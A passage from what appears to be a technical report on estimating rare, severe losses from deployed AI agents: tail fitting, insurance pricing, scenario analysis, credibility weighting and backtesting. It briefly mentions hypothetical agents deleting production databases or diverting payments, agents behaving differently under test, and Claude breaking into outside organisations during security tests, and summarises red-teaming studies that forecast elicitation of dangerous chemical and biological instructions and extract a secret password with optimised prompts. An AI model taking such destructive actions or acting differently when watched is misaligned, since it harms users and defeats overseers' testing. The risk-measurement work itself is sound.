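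The best-known data come from Moscadelli's 2004 study of about 47,000 losses at 89 banks. The estimated $\xi$ was above 1 in six of the eight business lines, and the highest was 1.39. Cirillo and Taleb say the estimate is significantly above 1 in three of the lines, while Chen and Wang say two. The line with the heaviest tail dominates a bank's total losses, so if one line has an infinite mean, the total does too.

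In *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006) described one consequence of this for managing risk, the "one loss causes ruin" problem, in which a single loss can use up all of a bank's capital. They also questioned whether spreading risk still helps. Far out in the tail, a large total loss from $k$ unrelated clients comes mainly from one client's enormous loss, and the VaR of the total is about $k^{\xi}$ times that of one client. With 100 clients and a $\xi$ of 0.8, this is about 40 times, so the insurer needs less capital per client than if it had only one. With a $\xi$ of 1.2, it is about 250 times, and each new client raises the capital needed per client.

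Trout and colleagues warn that new AI insurance policies could add catastrophic exposure faster than they add premiums. They expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for AI catastrophes costing more than $50 billion. Unlike the failure of a shared model, this mismatch between exposure and premiums would arise even if all the clients' incidents were independent.

### Cyber losses

Studies of cyber losses disagree about whether the mean is finite. The estimates Chen and Wang list, which come from work by Eling and others, imply an infinite mean. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) found a finite mean. It used a database of more than 200,000 complaints to the French Gendarmerie, which polices mainly rural areas and small towns, and an algorithm to choose the threshold.

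Both results may be right, since they describe different victims. Eling and Wirfs took 1,579 cyber incidents from a database of operational losses, whereas many of the French complaints came from individuals and small businesses, who have less to lose. An AI company could similarly underestimate a bank's losses if it priced the bank's cover using a curve fitted to small customers' losses.

*Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023) used a commercial database of 132,126 cyber events from 2008 to 2020. Only 3,792 had both a recorded loss and full details of the company. Among 668 losses in the information sector, the median was $37,740 and the mean was about $12 million. The largest loss, $5 billion, made up over 60% of the sector's total, so the mean depends mostly on that one entry.

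Such entries can also be unreliable, because reported figures may be rounded, incomplete or never fully paid. Peters and colleagues therefore tried leaving out some of the largest losses, and compared several ways of estimating the tail index. The estimates varied so much that the resulting premiums ranged from affordable to prohibitive. Leaving out doubtful losses reduces the effect of bad records on the estimate, but it has the same drawback as the trimming in Enríquez's "AI-VaR".

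*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) estimates how often events would happen that are several times larger than the largest in its data, the attack on users of the MOVEit file-transfer software. The estimates come from resampling the data 10,000 times and fitting a power law (a Pareto-type tail) to each sample. A statistical test could not rule out a lognormal distribution, which would make very large events rarer.

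The paper puts the loss from MOVEit at $1 billion and counts nine losses of that size between 1998 and 2026, or about one every three years. How often we should expect a $10 billion loss depends on the tail parameter $\xi$. It would happen about once in 55 years if $\xi$ is 0.8, and about once in 14 years if $\xi$ is 1.5. Twenty-eight years of records is too little data to tell which value is closer to the truth.

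### Can anyone fit a tail to AI incidents?

No study appears to have fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the financial losses from AI incidents. The public databases rarely give costs, so their data could not support such a fit. They give severity ratings instead. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses MIT's ratings of 1,498 incidents, which score each type of harm from 0 to 5. The paper uses only the order of the ratings, so a 4 is worse than a 3 by an unknown amount.

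The choice of how to convert such ratings to dollars would largely determine the estimate of $\xi$. Suppose a third as many incidents reach each rating as reach the one below it. If each rating represents twice the harm of the one below, $\xi$ is about 0.6 and the mean is finite. If it represents ten times the harm, the same incidents give a $\xi$ of about 2.1 and an infinite mean. A scale that stops at 5 also gives the worst incident on record the same rating as anything worse.

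Perrier suggests drawing extreme AI failures from a generalized Pareto distribution and having experts choose its shape parameter, $\xi$, until data are available. This is a reasonable way to compare scenarios, but the tail reflects the experts' opinion. Trout and colleagues see signs that AI losses are becoming more heavy-tailed. One is a lawsuit alleging that false statements by Google's AI search cost a solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. A handful of lawsuits is too little data to estimate $\xi$. If the tail is growing heavier, even a good fit to past losses would soon be out of date.

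The closest quantitative test concerns errors in language models' answers. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 questions to each of 21 open-weight models and had other language models grade every error on a scale up to 4. Human raters checked a sample of the grades. A pure power law was not the best fit for any of the models. Wang notes that a scale with an upper limit cannot show whether a tail is heavy.

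Wang also tested whether minor errors predict severe ones. Seismologists use a formula to relate small earthquakes to large ones. Wang fitted this formula to each model's errors on easy questions, then used it to predict the number of severe errors on hard questions. The prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models and within a factor of 1.5 for the other four. Models predicted to have more severe errors did tend to have more of them, but the correlation was modest (0.44).

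The main problem was that hard questions produced more errors than easy ones at every level of severity. The shape of the distribution mattered less, since the fitted slopes for the two groups were similar on average. A firm that moves its agents from routine edits to harder work could see the same increase in errors, and a tail fitted to the old log would then underestimate the frequency of large losses even if $\xi$ had not changed.

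Wang's results also depended on the threshold. Among the 14 models with a standard "dense" design, larger models had heavier tails when each model had its own threshold, but lighter tails when all of them shared one fixed threshold. The models were fairly small and were giving factual answers, so the study is evidence of how difficult extrapolation is, not an estimate for AI agents in use.

### Failures that are not in the log

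All these methods extrapolate from the kinds of failure already recorded. Suppose the insurer's 200 losses came from wrong edits and broken builds, with a $\xi$ of 0.2. Suppose also that one incident in a thousand is of a different kind, such as an agent sending a client's payments to a fraudster, and costs $50 million. There is an 82% chance that none of the 200 incidents is of this kind. The insurer would then estimate a 99.9% ES of $967,000, when the true figure is about $50 million. More data on wrong edits would narrow the interval around $967,000, but the estimate would remain far too low.

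Lam and Mottet's worst-case method would not solve this either, because it assumes that the density of losses has no unexpected bumps beyond the recorded range. A separate type of failure that usually costs $50 million would create such a bump. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which combines scenarios with statistics to analyse risks from advanced AI, argues that nobody can anticipate every route to an extreme loss. An analyst can still imagine some of these routes, or look for them in tests of the AI model, but their probabilities then come from outside the log.

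A quiet window causes a more basic problem, because peaks over threshold needs some fairly large losses with the same causes as the largest ones. In the 52-week example, a quiet year consists of 52 losses of $10,000, so any threshold leaves either 52 identical losses or none, and there is no range of sizes to fit.

Defenders of extreme value theory can accept all of this and still prefer it to historical simulation. Shevchenko and Peters argue that banks have to use a model that extends beyond the data, because no bank has enough losses to read off the 99.9% level. Historical simulation assumes that losses larger than the record have zero probability. This is wrong, because there is an even chance that the next 200 incidents will include a new record. A fitted tail also relies on an assumption about these losses, but the assumption is visible in the value of $\xi$, which other people can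 challenge.

This defence is convincing as long as the analyst reports the range. A single ES figure of $967,000 from ten exceedances would look more precise than the data allow, and could mislead people more than a historical estimate they know to be crude.

The range matters less for some decisions, such as pricing a policy that caps the payout. Suppose the insurer covers only the part of each loss between $100,000 and $1 million. The expected payout per incident is about $6,100 if $\xi$ is 0.2, $10,200 if it is 0.8 and $12,700 if it is 1.2. The insurer could base its premium on the highest figure and still offer a usable policy, even though the ES for these three tails is $967,000, $14.3 million and infinity. The client bears the losses above $1 million, where the estimate is least certain.

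## Adding evidence from outside the log

In the 52-week example, the analyst cannot tell from a quiet year's losses how often a severe week happens, however they weight or fit them. That evidence has to come from outside the log of losses. It can come from near misses, other organisations' records, similar work done without AI, written scenarios or tests of the AI model, though each of these can also mislead.

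### Near misses

A near miss is a failure that a safeguard or luck kept from becoming severe. Suppose the firm's agent tried to delete the production database nine times last year, and a backup saved the data each time. In separate drills, staff found that restoring from the backup fails one time in ten. The chance of avoiding a severe loss in all nine attempts was $0.9^9$, or 39%. If nothing changes, the firm should expect 0.9 severe incidents from this cause next year, but an estimate based only on its recorded losses would be zero.

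The estimate is too low if an agent that can delete the database can also delete the backup, because the drills assume an intact backup. It also covers only severe incidents that begin with the same failure. The number of wrong edits may be no help in estimating how often an agent will send money to a fraudster. Wang's predictions of severe errors from minor ones, for example, were mostly too low. No study appears to have used records of AI agents to test whether near misses predict severe losses.

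Firms also record near misses unevenly, so a sudden rise may only mean that staff have started reporting them. Trout and colleagues note that a failing agent often appears to be working normally while it produces plausible but wrong output. They admire NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation incidents, but doubt that AI developers would volunteer near misses that could hurt their reputations, so they expect that some disclosure will have to be mandatory.

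### Records from other organisations

If 20 similar, unrelated firms each have a 2% chance of a severe incident in any given week, their combined log will contain about 21 severe weeks a year. The chance that it contains none is less than one in a billion. If all 20 run the same AI model, however, their severe weeks may coincide, with none at any firm in between.

Firms and insurers are often reluctant to share such records. Cyber insurers long kept their claims data private for a competitive edge, and major ones formed a data-sharing partnership, CyberAcuView, only in 2021. Trout and colleagues argue that secrecy offers less advantage for AI, because data about a fast-changing technology lose their value within months. That loss of value also limits the usefulness of pooled data. In anaesthesia, where American insurers and doctors have pooled malpractice claims for decades, patient deaths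 fell from about 1 in 10,000 in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, so an insurer still using the older figure in the 1990s would have overestimated deaths tenfold.

Pooled data can also understate risk. *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data* (2009) warns of reporting and survival biases in the databases that banks share. *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (2009) points out that survival bias arises because nobody has the data of every company that collapsed. A firm that goes bankrupt because of its AI agent may never report its last and largest loss to the pool.

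### Similar work done without AI

Insurers have decades of claims for data breaches, bad financial advice, defamation and copyright infringement. Trout and colleagues reason that a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so. Old claims are therefore a reasonable guide to what one such incident costs, but a poorer guide to how often incidents happen, because an agent can repeat a mistake across thousands of accounts before anyone notices.

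Perrier suggests starting with the distribution of outcomes from before the firm adopted AI, then refitting it as data on the AI system arrive. A goodness-of-fit test shows whether the old distribution's shape still matches. This works for routine outcomes, but the test is weak for severe failures. If the chance of a severe failure is 2% a week and the firm runs 1,000 tasks a week, about one task in 50,000 fails severely. The first 10,000 tasks then have an 82% chance of containing no severe failures, in which case the old distribution could pass the test without being checked against any. Perrier also suggests having experts choose the tail, which avoids this problem.

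### Written scenarios

Some failures have never happened, so they appear in no firm's records and in no stress period taken from past data, but people can still describe them. For the US government's terrorism insurance programme, insurers had to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The instructions specified the amounts of explosive and caesium and the wind direction.

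*Dark Speculation* proposes a permanent version of this exercise for advanced AI. An agency would write a detailed scenario, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate its probability and cost. The agency would add the result to the estimate from observed incidents, publish the scenario with the revised figure, and start on another scenario. Insurers in the terrorism exercise had to estimate only losses, so estimating probabilities is the harder part of the proposal.

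In the earlier example, an agent sends a client's payments to a fraudster, which costs $50 million and accounts for one incident in a thousand. A firm with 40 incidents a year has about a 4% chance of this happening in any year, which adds $2 million to its expected annual loss. An analyst who leaves the scenario out underestimates the expected loss by that amount.

If underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, as the paper assumes in its mathematical model, their guesses make the estimate noisier but do not bias it. But people may overrate vivid catastrophes, which is one reason to separate the writers from the underwriters. The paper shows that this separation helps if underwriters get better at spotting unlikely stories as the imagined harm grows, but it does not test whether they do. It also notes that writers favour familiar kinds of event, and that an analyst who has priced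 many scenarios may become overconfident about those nobody has thought of.

### Testing the model itself

A firm can run its agent on realistic tasks in a test environment and count the severe failures. Testing might cover a year's worth of tasks in days, but a simple count has the same problem as a quiet log. If the true rate were one severe failure per 50,000 tasks, the firm would need 150,000 tasks without a failure before the rule of three gave an upper bound that low.

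In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring how likely each input is to cause a failure. A language model generates text partly at random, so the same prompt might produce a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. The *elicitation probability* of a prompt is the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If the researchers are looking for one exact answer, they can calculate this directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Otherwise, they sample hundreds of replies and count how many show the behaviour.

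They then convert each probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p).$$

The score rises with $p$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory gives reason to expect that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls roughly in a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. If people will send the model $n$ prompts in real use, the highest score should be close to the one that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ and solving gives the forecast:

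$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}.$$

This means each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor. Suppose a firm tests 1,000 prompts, and the most dangerous has an elicitation probability of $10^{-3}$ and the tenth most dangerous $10^{-4}$. For simplicity, we draw the line through these two points instead of fitting all ten. The exponent goes from $-4$ to $-3$, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor again gives a predicted probability of $10^{-2.25}$ for the worst of 10,000 prompts.

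| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | forecast |

If all the prompts lie on this line, running each of the 1,000 test prompts once would have about a 0.5% chance of producing a failure. Running 100,000 prompts once each would have about a 50% chance of producing at least one, even though the worst prompt has only a 2% chance of causing a failure.

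Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four models from Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 families. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, versus 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten.

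The researchers note that the forecast uses only ten of the test prompts, so it depends heavily on which prompts are in the test. They checked it on sets of prompts up to about a thousand times larger than the test, but real use can involve billions of prompts. They also drew the test prompts and the larger sets from the same source, whereas attackers change their prompts once they learn how a model responds.

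### When the test lacks a rare kind of input

Even when both sets come from the same source, a small test can miss a whole class of prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They scored each prompt by the chance that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, it was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

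The forecast error can come from three sources. The first is chance in which prompts are in the test, which tends to make the forecast slightly too high when there are ten scores. The second is a true tail that bends away from the straight line, which can make the forecast wrong in either direction. The third is a rare, dangerous kind of prompt that occurs in real use but not in the test. The line then describes only the common prompts, and the forecast is too low. A bend in the tail could also produce the eleven low forecasts, so they do not prove that the test lacked such prompts.

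The forecast can also be too high, as it often was with larger tests and other scores, such as reply length, probably because those scores have an upper limit. On a wider set of flagged prompts, a score for offensive first words gave forecasts that were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. An analyst therefore can't correct the forecast by multiplying by a fixed factor.

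Schwarzer and Niekum studied the missing class directly by telling a model to keep a password secret and then trying to extract it. The most effective prompts, which an algorithm had optimised against the model, made up only 0.32% of the total. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment with 891 prompts usually contains at least one.

A quiet window misses its rare class in the same way. If the common cases carry no information about the rare class, neither an analyst nor a tester can recover it by fitting ordinary weeks or prompts more carefully. The tester has the advantage of being able to add a suspected kind of prompt and then reduce its weight to match its share of real use, but has to think of that kind of prompt first and know its share. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that provoking many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test,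 and Claude's break-ins at outside organisations happened during security tests.

Their own remedy is to change the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, make the forecast, and adjust the model to reduce the error. These adjustments could also make the model more predictable by making it more dangerous. In a run without protection against this, the error fell, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk score.

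In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets. An earlier attempt on such prompts had ruined the models, leaving most of their replies made up of asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters and tested them on the same kinds of prompt they had used in training. No one has shown that the method helps with a kind of failure for which there are no collected examples.

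### Pricing insurance with little loss history

Trout and colleagues want insurers to combine several of these sources in the premium formula described earlier. Insurers would estimate severity from AI incidents, older claims, and *red teaming*, which means trying to make the system fail as badly as possible. Until there is enough claims history, they would estimate the probability by running the system on tasks like those the client gives it. These tests measure the client's own system as it is now, and the insurer would require new ones regularly, for example every quarter.

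Suppose an insurer covers severe incidents at the 52-week firm, with a severity of $1 million, a probability of 1 in 50,000 tasks and an exposure of 52,000 tasks a year. The expected loss is $1.04 million. The insurer takes off 20% for good safeguards, adds 20% because the firm works in finance, and adds 25% for failures that could hit many clients at once. Dividing by one minus a 10% profit margin gives a premium of

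$$\frac{1.04\times0.8\times1.2\times1.25}{1-0.1}\approx \$1.39\text{ million}.$$

If the insurer used only the log from a quiet year, the same formula would give zero. The adjustments in the example are invented, but insurers have made similar ones. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security.

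The probability is the least reliable number in the formula. Tests can measure how often an agent gives wrong advice, but measuring a rate of 1 in 50,000 requires a very large test or an extrapolation like the one above. An agent may also behave differently in a test than in actual use. Trout and colleagues suggest rewarding clients who share their test scores, but if sharing is voluntary, clients with poor scores will keep them private. Stand-alone policies for AI risks currently pay at most $50 million. Insurers limit their exposure to shared failures mainly by capping payouts in this way and excluding failures of the underlying AI model.

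### Credibility weighting

An analyst with an outside estimate and a quiet log has to decide how much each should count. Actuaries do this with *credibility theory*. Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2009), in *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory*, use it to estimate banks' rare, large losses from a bank's own data, industry data and expert opinion. In its simplest form, the combined estimate is

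$$\hat p = Z\,\frac{k}{n}+(1-Z)\,m,\qquad Z=\frac{n}{n+K}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of severe weeks in the firm's $n$ weeks of records, $m$ is the outside estimate and $Z$ is the weight on the firm's own log. The constant $K$ is the average variance within a firm's record divided by the variance between firms. When firms are alike, $K$ is large and the outside estimate gets most of the weight, but the firm's own log gets more weight if firms differ widely.

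Suppose a pool of similar firms has an average weekly chance of 2%, and the chances at individual firms have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Then

$$K=\frac{0.02-0.02^2-0.01^2}{0.01^2}=195,$$

so the pool counts as much as 195 weeks of the firm's own records. After 52 quiet weeks, $Z$ is 52/247, or 21%. The combined estimate is 79% of 2%, or about 1.6% a week. The table repeats this for pools whose members are more alike or more varied. The ES column assumes that a severe week costs $1 million, which the analyst also has to learn from outside.

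| Standard deviation between firms | Weight on own log | Estimate after a quiet year | Estimate after three severe weeks | 97.5% ES after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 6% | 1.9% | 2.2% | $753,000 |
| 1 point | 21% | 1.6% | 2.8% | $635,000 |
| 2 points | 52% | 1.0% | 4.0% | $390,000 |
| Own log only | 100% | 0% | 5.8% | $10,000 |

The true ES in the example is $802,000. Even with the most varied pool, the combined estimate is 39 times the estimate from the firm's own quiet log. If severe weeks come in bursts of four, the year counts as only about 13 independent weeks, so the weight on the log in the middle case falls from 21% to about 6%.

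The analyst can add an expert's opinion in the same way. Suppose an underwriter who has inspected the firm puts the chance of a severe week at 4%, and the analyst gives this opinion the same weight as 50 weeks of data. The pool contributes the equivalent of 3.9 severe weeks in 195, the underwriter 2 in 50 and the firm's own log 0 in 52. The total is 5.9 in 297, or 2.0%. This matches the pool's rate, because the underwriter's higher estimate offsets the firm's quiet year.

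This arithmetic assumes that each source provides separate information. If the underwriter based the 4% on the pool, the analyst has counted the pool twice. *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data* assumes for convenience that experts' opinions are independent, but people who read the same scenario are likely to make similar mistakes. Errors in the outside estimate also carry into the combined estimate. If the pool recorded only half of its members' severe incidents, its average would be 1% instead of 2%, and a quiet year would lower the combined estimate further.

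### Are scenario probabilities just guesses?

Critics of scenario analysis object that nobody can know the probability of an event that has never happened. In the payments example, an underwriter who is wrong by a factor of four could put the annual chance at 1% or 16% instead of 4%. The expected annual loss would then be $0.5 million or $8 million instead of $2 million.

The usual reply is that leaving the scenario out amounts to assigning it a probability of zero. *Dark Speculation* goes too far in arguing that even biased speculation gives a better estimate than none, provided it produces new scenarios. The guess of 16% makes the estimate wrong by $6 million a year, while leaving the scenario out makes it wrong by only $2 million. A firm that acted on the high guess could pay for protection it does not need.

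*The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* describes scenario analysis as "very subjective" on its own but powerful when combined with loss data. The combination works when there are losses to compare with the guesses, but a quiet year barely helps to choose between guesses of 1% and 16% for the annual probability of the payments fraud. A year without the fraud has a 99% chance if the first guess is right and an 84% chance if the second is.

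The history of nuclear insurance offers some support for careful guesses. Before nuclear insurers had much experience of accidents, they estimated one serious incident in about 400 reactor-years, which a later study found to be the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period estimated one in 20,000, which was far too low. Trout and colleagues, who report this case, partly credit the insurers' site inspections and engineering staff. It is a single case, and many of the people who cite it work in insurance, but it suggests that guesses are better when the people making them have examined the system closely.

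Some decisions do not need a precise probability. Suppose having a person approve every large payment would cost the firm $200,000 a year and prevent most of the loss from fraud. Even with the lowest guess of 1%, the expected loss is $500,000 a year, so the firm should introduce the check whichever underwriter is right.

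## Testing whether the estimate is too low, and reporting it

A *backtest* compares past risk estimates with the losses that followed them. For VaR, the analyst counts *exceedances*, the weeks in which the loss was larger than the VaR estimated beforehand. A 99% VaR should have about one exceedance in 100 weeks, and many more suggest the estimate is too low.

Suppose the firm in the 52-week example believes that 1% of weeks are severe, but 2% actually are. For the coming year, it states a weekly 99% VaR of $10,000 and a 97.5% ES of $406,000. The correct VaR is $1 million, and the correct ES is $802,000. Losses will exceed the stated VaR in 2% of weeks, twice the intended rate. Would a backtest detect this?

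### Counting exceedances

The standard test comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. If $x$ of $T$ losses exceed the VaR, $p$ is the intended share and $\hat p=x/T$ the observed one, the statistic is

$$LR=2\ln\left[\left(\frac{1-\hat p}{1-p}\right)^{T-x}\left(\frac{\hat p}{p}\right)^{x}\right].$$

The statistic is zero when the two shares match. A value above 3.84 rejects the estimate at the 5% level, so a correct estimate should be rejected about 5% of the time. Over 52 weeks, the statistic is 1.0 with no exceedances, 0.4 with one, 2.5 with two and 5.7 with three. The test therefore rejects the firm's estimate only if there are three or more exceedances, which happens in 9% of years. In 35% of years there are none.

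A longer log helps slowly. The table uses an exact, one-sided version of the test, which looks only for too many exceedances.

| Length of log | Exceedances needed to reject | Chance of detecting the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 9% |
| 2 years | 4 | 16% |
| 5 years | 6 | 42% |
| 10 years | 10 | 59% |

The usual formula for the number of weeks that gives an 80% chance of detection is

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.01\times0.99}+0.842\sqrt{0.02\times0.98}}{0.02-0.01}\right)^2\approx 790,$$

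or about 15 years. The exact test needs nearer 850 weeks, because exceedances come in whole numbers.

Even banks, which have daily data, struggle to detect risk estimates that are too low. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, reports that a year of daily results has a 65% chance of revealing that a bank's 1% value at risk (VaR) is really a 3% VaR. Two years of results raise the chance to roughly 90%.

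Clustering weakens the test further. If severe weeks come in bursts of four, a firm that correctly estimates that 1% of its weeks are severe will still have three or more severe weeks in 12% of years, compared with 23% for a firm whose true share is 2%. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is too low.

### Bunched exceedances

An estimate can have the right number of exceedances and still be wrong for weeks at a time. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, proposed checking whether an exceedance makes another one more likely in the next period. Let $n_{01}$ be the number of times an ordinary week preceded an exceedance, $n_{11}$ the number of times one exceedance followed another, and so on. The chance of an exceedance is $\pi_0=n_{01}/(n_{00}+n_{01})$ after an ordinary week, $\pi_1=n_{11}/(n_{10}+n_{11})$ after an exceedance, and $\pi$ overall. The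 test statistic is

$$LR_{\text{ind}}=2\left[n_{00}\ln\frac{1-\pi_0}{1-\pi}+n_{01}\ln\frac{\pi_0}{\pi}+n_{10}\ln\frac{1-\pi_1}{1-\pi}+n_{11}\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi}\right],$$

again with a threshold of 3.84.

*Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) shows why both tests are useful. It used each of six methods to set a single VaR for a US share fund over 572 trading days. With simple resampling of past returns, losses exceeded the 99% VaR on five days, close to the expected number, so the estimate passed the count test. But all six estimates failed the independence test because the exceedances were concentrated in turbulent periods.

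In the 52-week example, four severe weeks in a row in the middle of the year give a statistic of 13.9, which clearly fails the test. But 76% of years contain no severe week, so there is nothing to test. The method also compares only neighbouring weeks, so it can miss incidents that recur every second week. Campbell describes a 5% VaR with a 20% chance of an exceedance after a previous one and a 4.2% chance otherwise. With a year of daily data, the test detects this clustering 56% of the time.

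### Testing expected shortfall

After a proof in 2011 that ES lacks a property useful for ranking forecasts, many people concluded that nobody could backtest it. Acerbi and Szekely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, disagreed and proposed three tests. Let $L_t$ be the loss in week $t$ and $I_t$ equal 1 if it exceeds the stated VaR and 0 otherwise. With $x$ exceedances in $T$ weeks, the first two tests use

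$$Z_1=1-\frac{1}{x}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{L_t I_t}{\mathrm{ES}_t},\qquad Z_2=1-\frac{1}{T(1-\alpha)}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{L_t I_t}{\mathrm{ES}_t}.$$

$Z_1$ and $Z_2$ should both be about zero on average, and a negative value suggests that the stated ES is too low. $Z_1$ measures only the size of the exceedances, while $Z_2$ combines their size and number. The third test uses where every loss falls in the full forecast distribution.

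In simulations with 250 daily returns, when losses were 22% larger than forecast, $Z_2$ detected the error 52% of the time, compared with 37% for a count of VaR exceedances. When the VaR was right but the tail was heavier than forecast, $Z_1$ did better. In one such case, it detected the error 73% of the time, compared with 29% for $Z_2$ and 25% for the count.

These gains disappear on the firm's log. $Z_1$ can't be calculated without an exceedance, and $Z_2$ takes its best possible score, +1, after a quiet year. One severe week brings $Z_2$ to −0.9, two to −2.8 and three to −4.7. Since every severe week lowers $Z_2$ by the same amount, the score contains no more information than the count. The firm again fails at the 5% level only after three severe weeks, which happens 9% of the time.

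Acerbi and Szekely also found that a fixed threshold of −0.7 works as a 5% test for most of the distributions they tried. But on this log, a firm that was right about the 1% would fall below −0.7 after a single severe week, so it would fail the test in 41% of years rather than 5%. An analyst should instead simulate the threshold from the firm's own stated distribution.

The debate about whether ES can be backtested continues. *General properties of backtestable statistics* (2017), by the same two researchers, gives a formal definition of a backtest under which ES is not backtestable. MSCI's *Adaptive Backtest for Expected Shortfall* (2017) describes ES as only approximately testable. For an incident log, the shortage of severe losses is a much larger obstacle than this theoretical problem.

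Newer tests get more information from the same data. *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting* (2018) presents a test that detected wrong forecasts more often than four competing tests in simulations. *Multinomial VaR backtests* counts exceedances at several levels, such as 95% and 99%, and finds that at least four levels are needed for a clear gain. In an experiment by Campbell, however, the ordinary count detected that historical simulation was inaccurate only 11.8% of the time with a year of daily data, and using four ranges of loss raised this to only 14.8%. Such tests also get most of their information from moderate losses, which the 52-week example doesn't have.

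Another recent method lets the analyst check the result after every observation, without choosing a sample size in advance. It works like a bet against the forecast, in which the bettor's wealth grows if losses are worse than stated. If the forecast is sound, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting stake. *On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) simulated moderately heavy-tailed losses (a $\xi$ of 0.2) with the 99% VaR and ES both stated at 60% of their true size. The bet needed 2,090 observations, or 40 years of weekly records, to have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. It can gain only when a loss exceeds the stated VaR, so it gains nothing in a quiet year.

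### Pooling many deployments

Twenty similar, unrelated firms produce 1,040 weekly records a year. If they all estimate the chance of a severe week at 1% when it is 2%, counting exceedances across all the firms has about an 83% chance of exposing the error within one year. A single firm would need over 15 years of records for the same chance.

Shared causes take much of this back. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two deployments' severe weeks. For a test of the average rate, $m$ deployments observed for $n$ weeks are worth about

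$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent weeks. In the earlier example of an insurer with 200 clients, half of each client's risk came from failures of one underlying model, which makes $\rho$ about 0.5. Its 10,400 client-weeks are worth about 104 independent weeks, and adding more clients would barely raise that number.

Ignoring the correlation also produces false alarms. Suppose the 20 firms are right that each has a 1% chance of an exceedance each week, but every exceedance comes from a shared model that fails at all 20 firms at once. At least one such failure happens in 41% of years, and each failure adds 20 exceedances. The pooled test rejects at 17, so it would reject a correct estimate in 41% of years. An analyst can avoid this by counting a shared failure as one event, but this loses most of the extra data gained by pooling.

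### Simulating logs with a known risk

The log is too short to test the estimate directly, but an analyst can test the estimation method on simulated logs. The analyst defines several processes that could plausibly have produced the real log, simulates many logs from each, and compares the resulting estimates with the risk built into that process. Pitera and Schmidt's simulated returns, described earlier, served the same purpose.

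The table does this for historical simulation with a 52-week window. In each row, a severe week costs $1 million and its long-run or current probability is 2%. The process in each row is simple enough to solve exactly.

| Process | Quiet windows | Average shortfall of 97.5% ES | Chance that next week's loss exceeds the 99% VaR estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent weeks | 35% | 29% | 0.7% |
| Calm and dangerous periods | 55% | 49% | 0.6% |
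| Use doubling every six months | 57% | 55% | 1.1% |
| Bursts of four | 76% | 69% | 0.4% |

The last column shows the exceedance rate that a long backtest of VaR would find. It stays near or below the permitted 1% in every row, even where the average ES estimate is less than a third of the true value. The process with the worst ES estimates has the fewest exceedances, because the first week of a burst puts a $1 million loss in the window. That raises the VaR estimate to $1 million, so the next three weeks don't exceed it. Exceedances are then always more than a year apart, so the test for bunching doesn't detect the problem either. With this estimator, the VaR backtest would miss the problem even with more data.

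Simulation can check upper bounds too. A 95% bound should fall below the true probability at most 5% of the time. If 10% of weeks are severe, the standard bound is too low in about 3% of 52-week windows when severe weeks occur independently, but in about 25% when they come in bursts of four.

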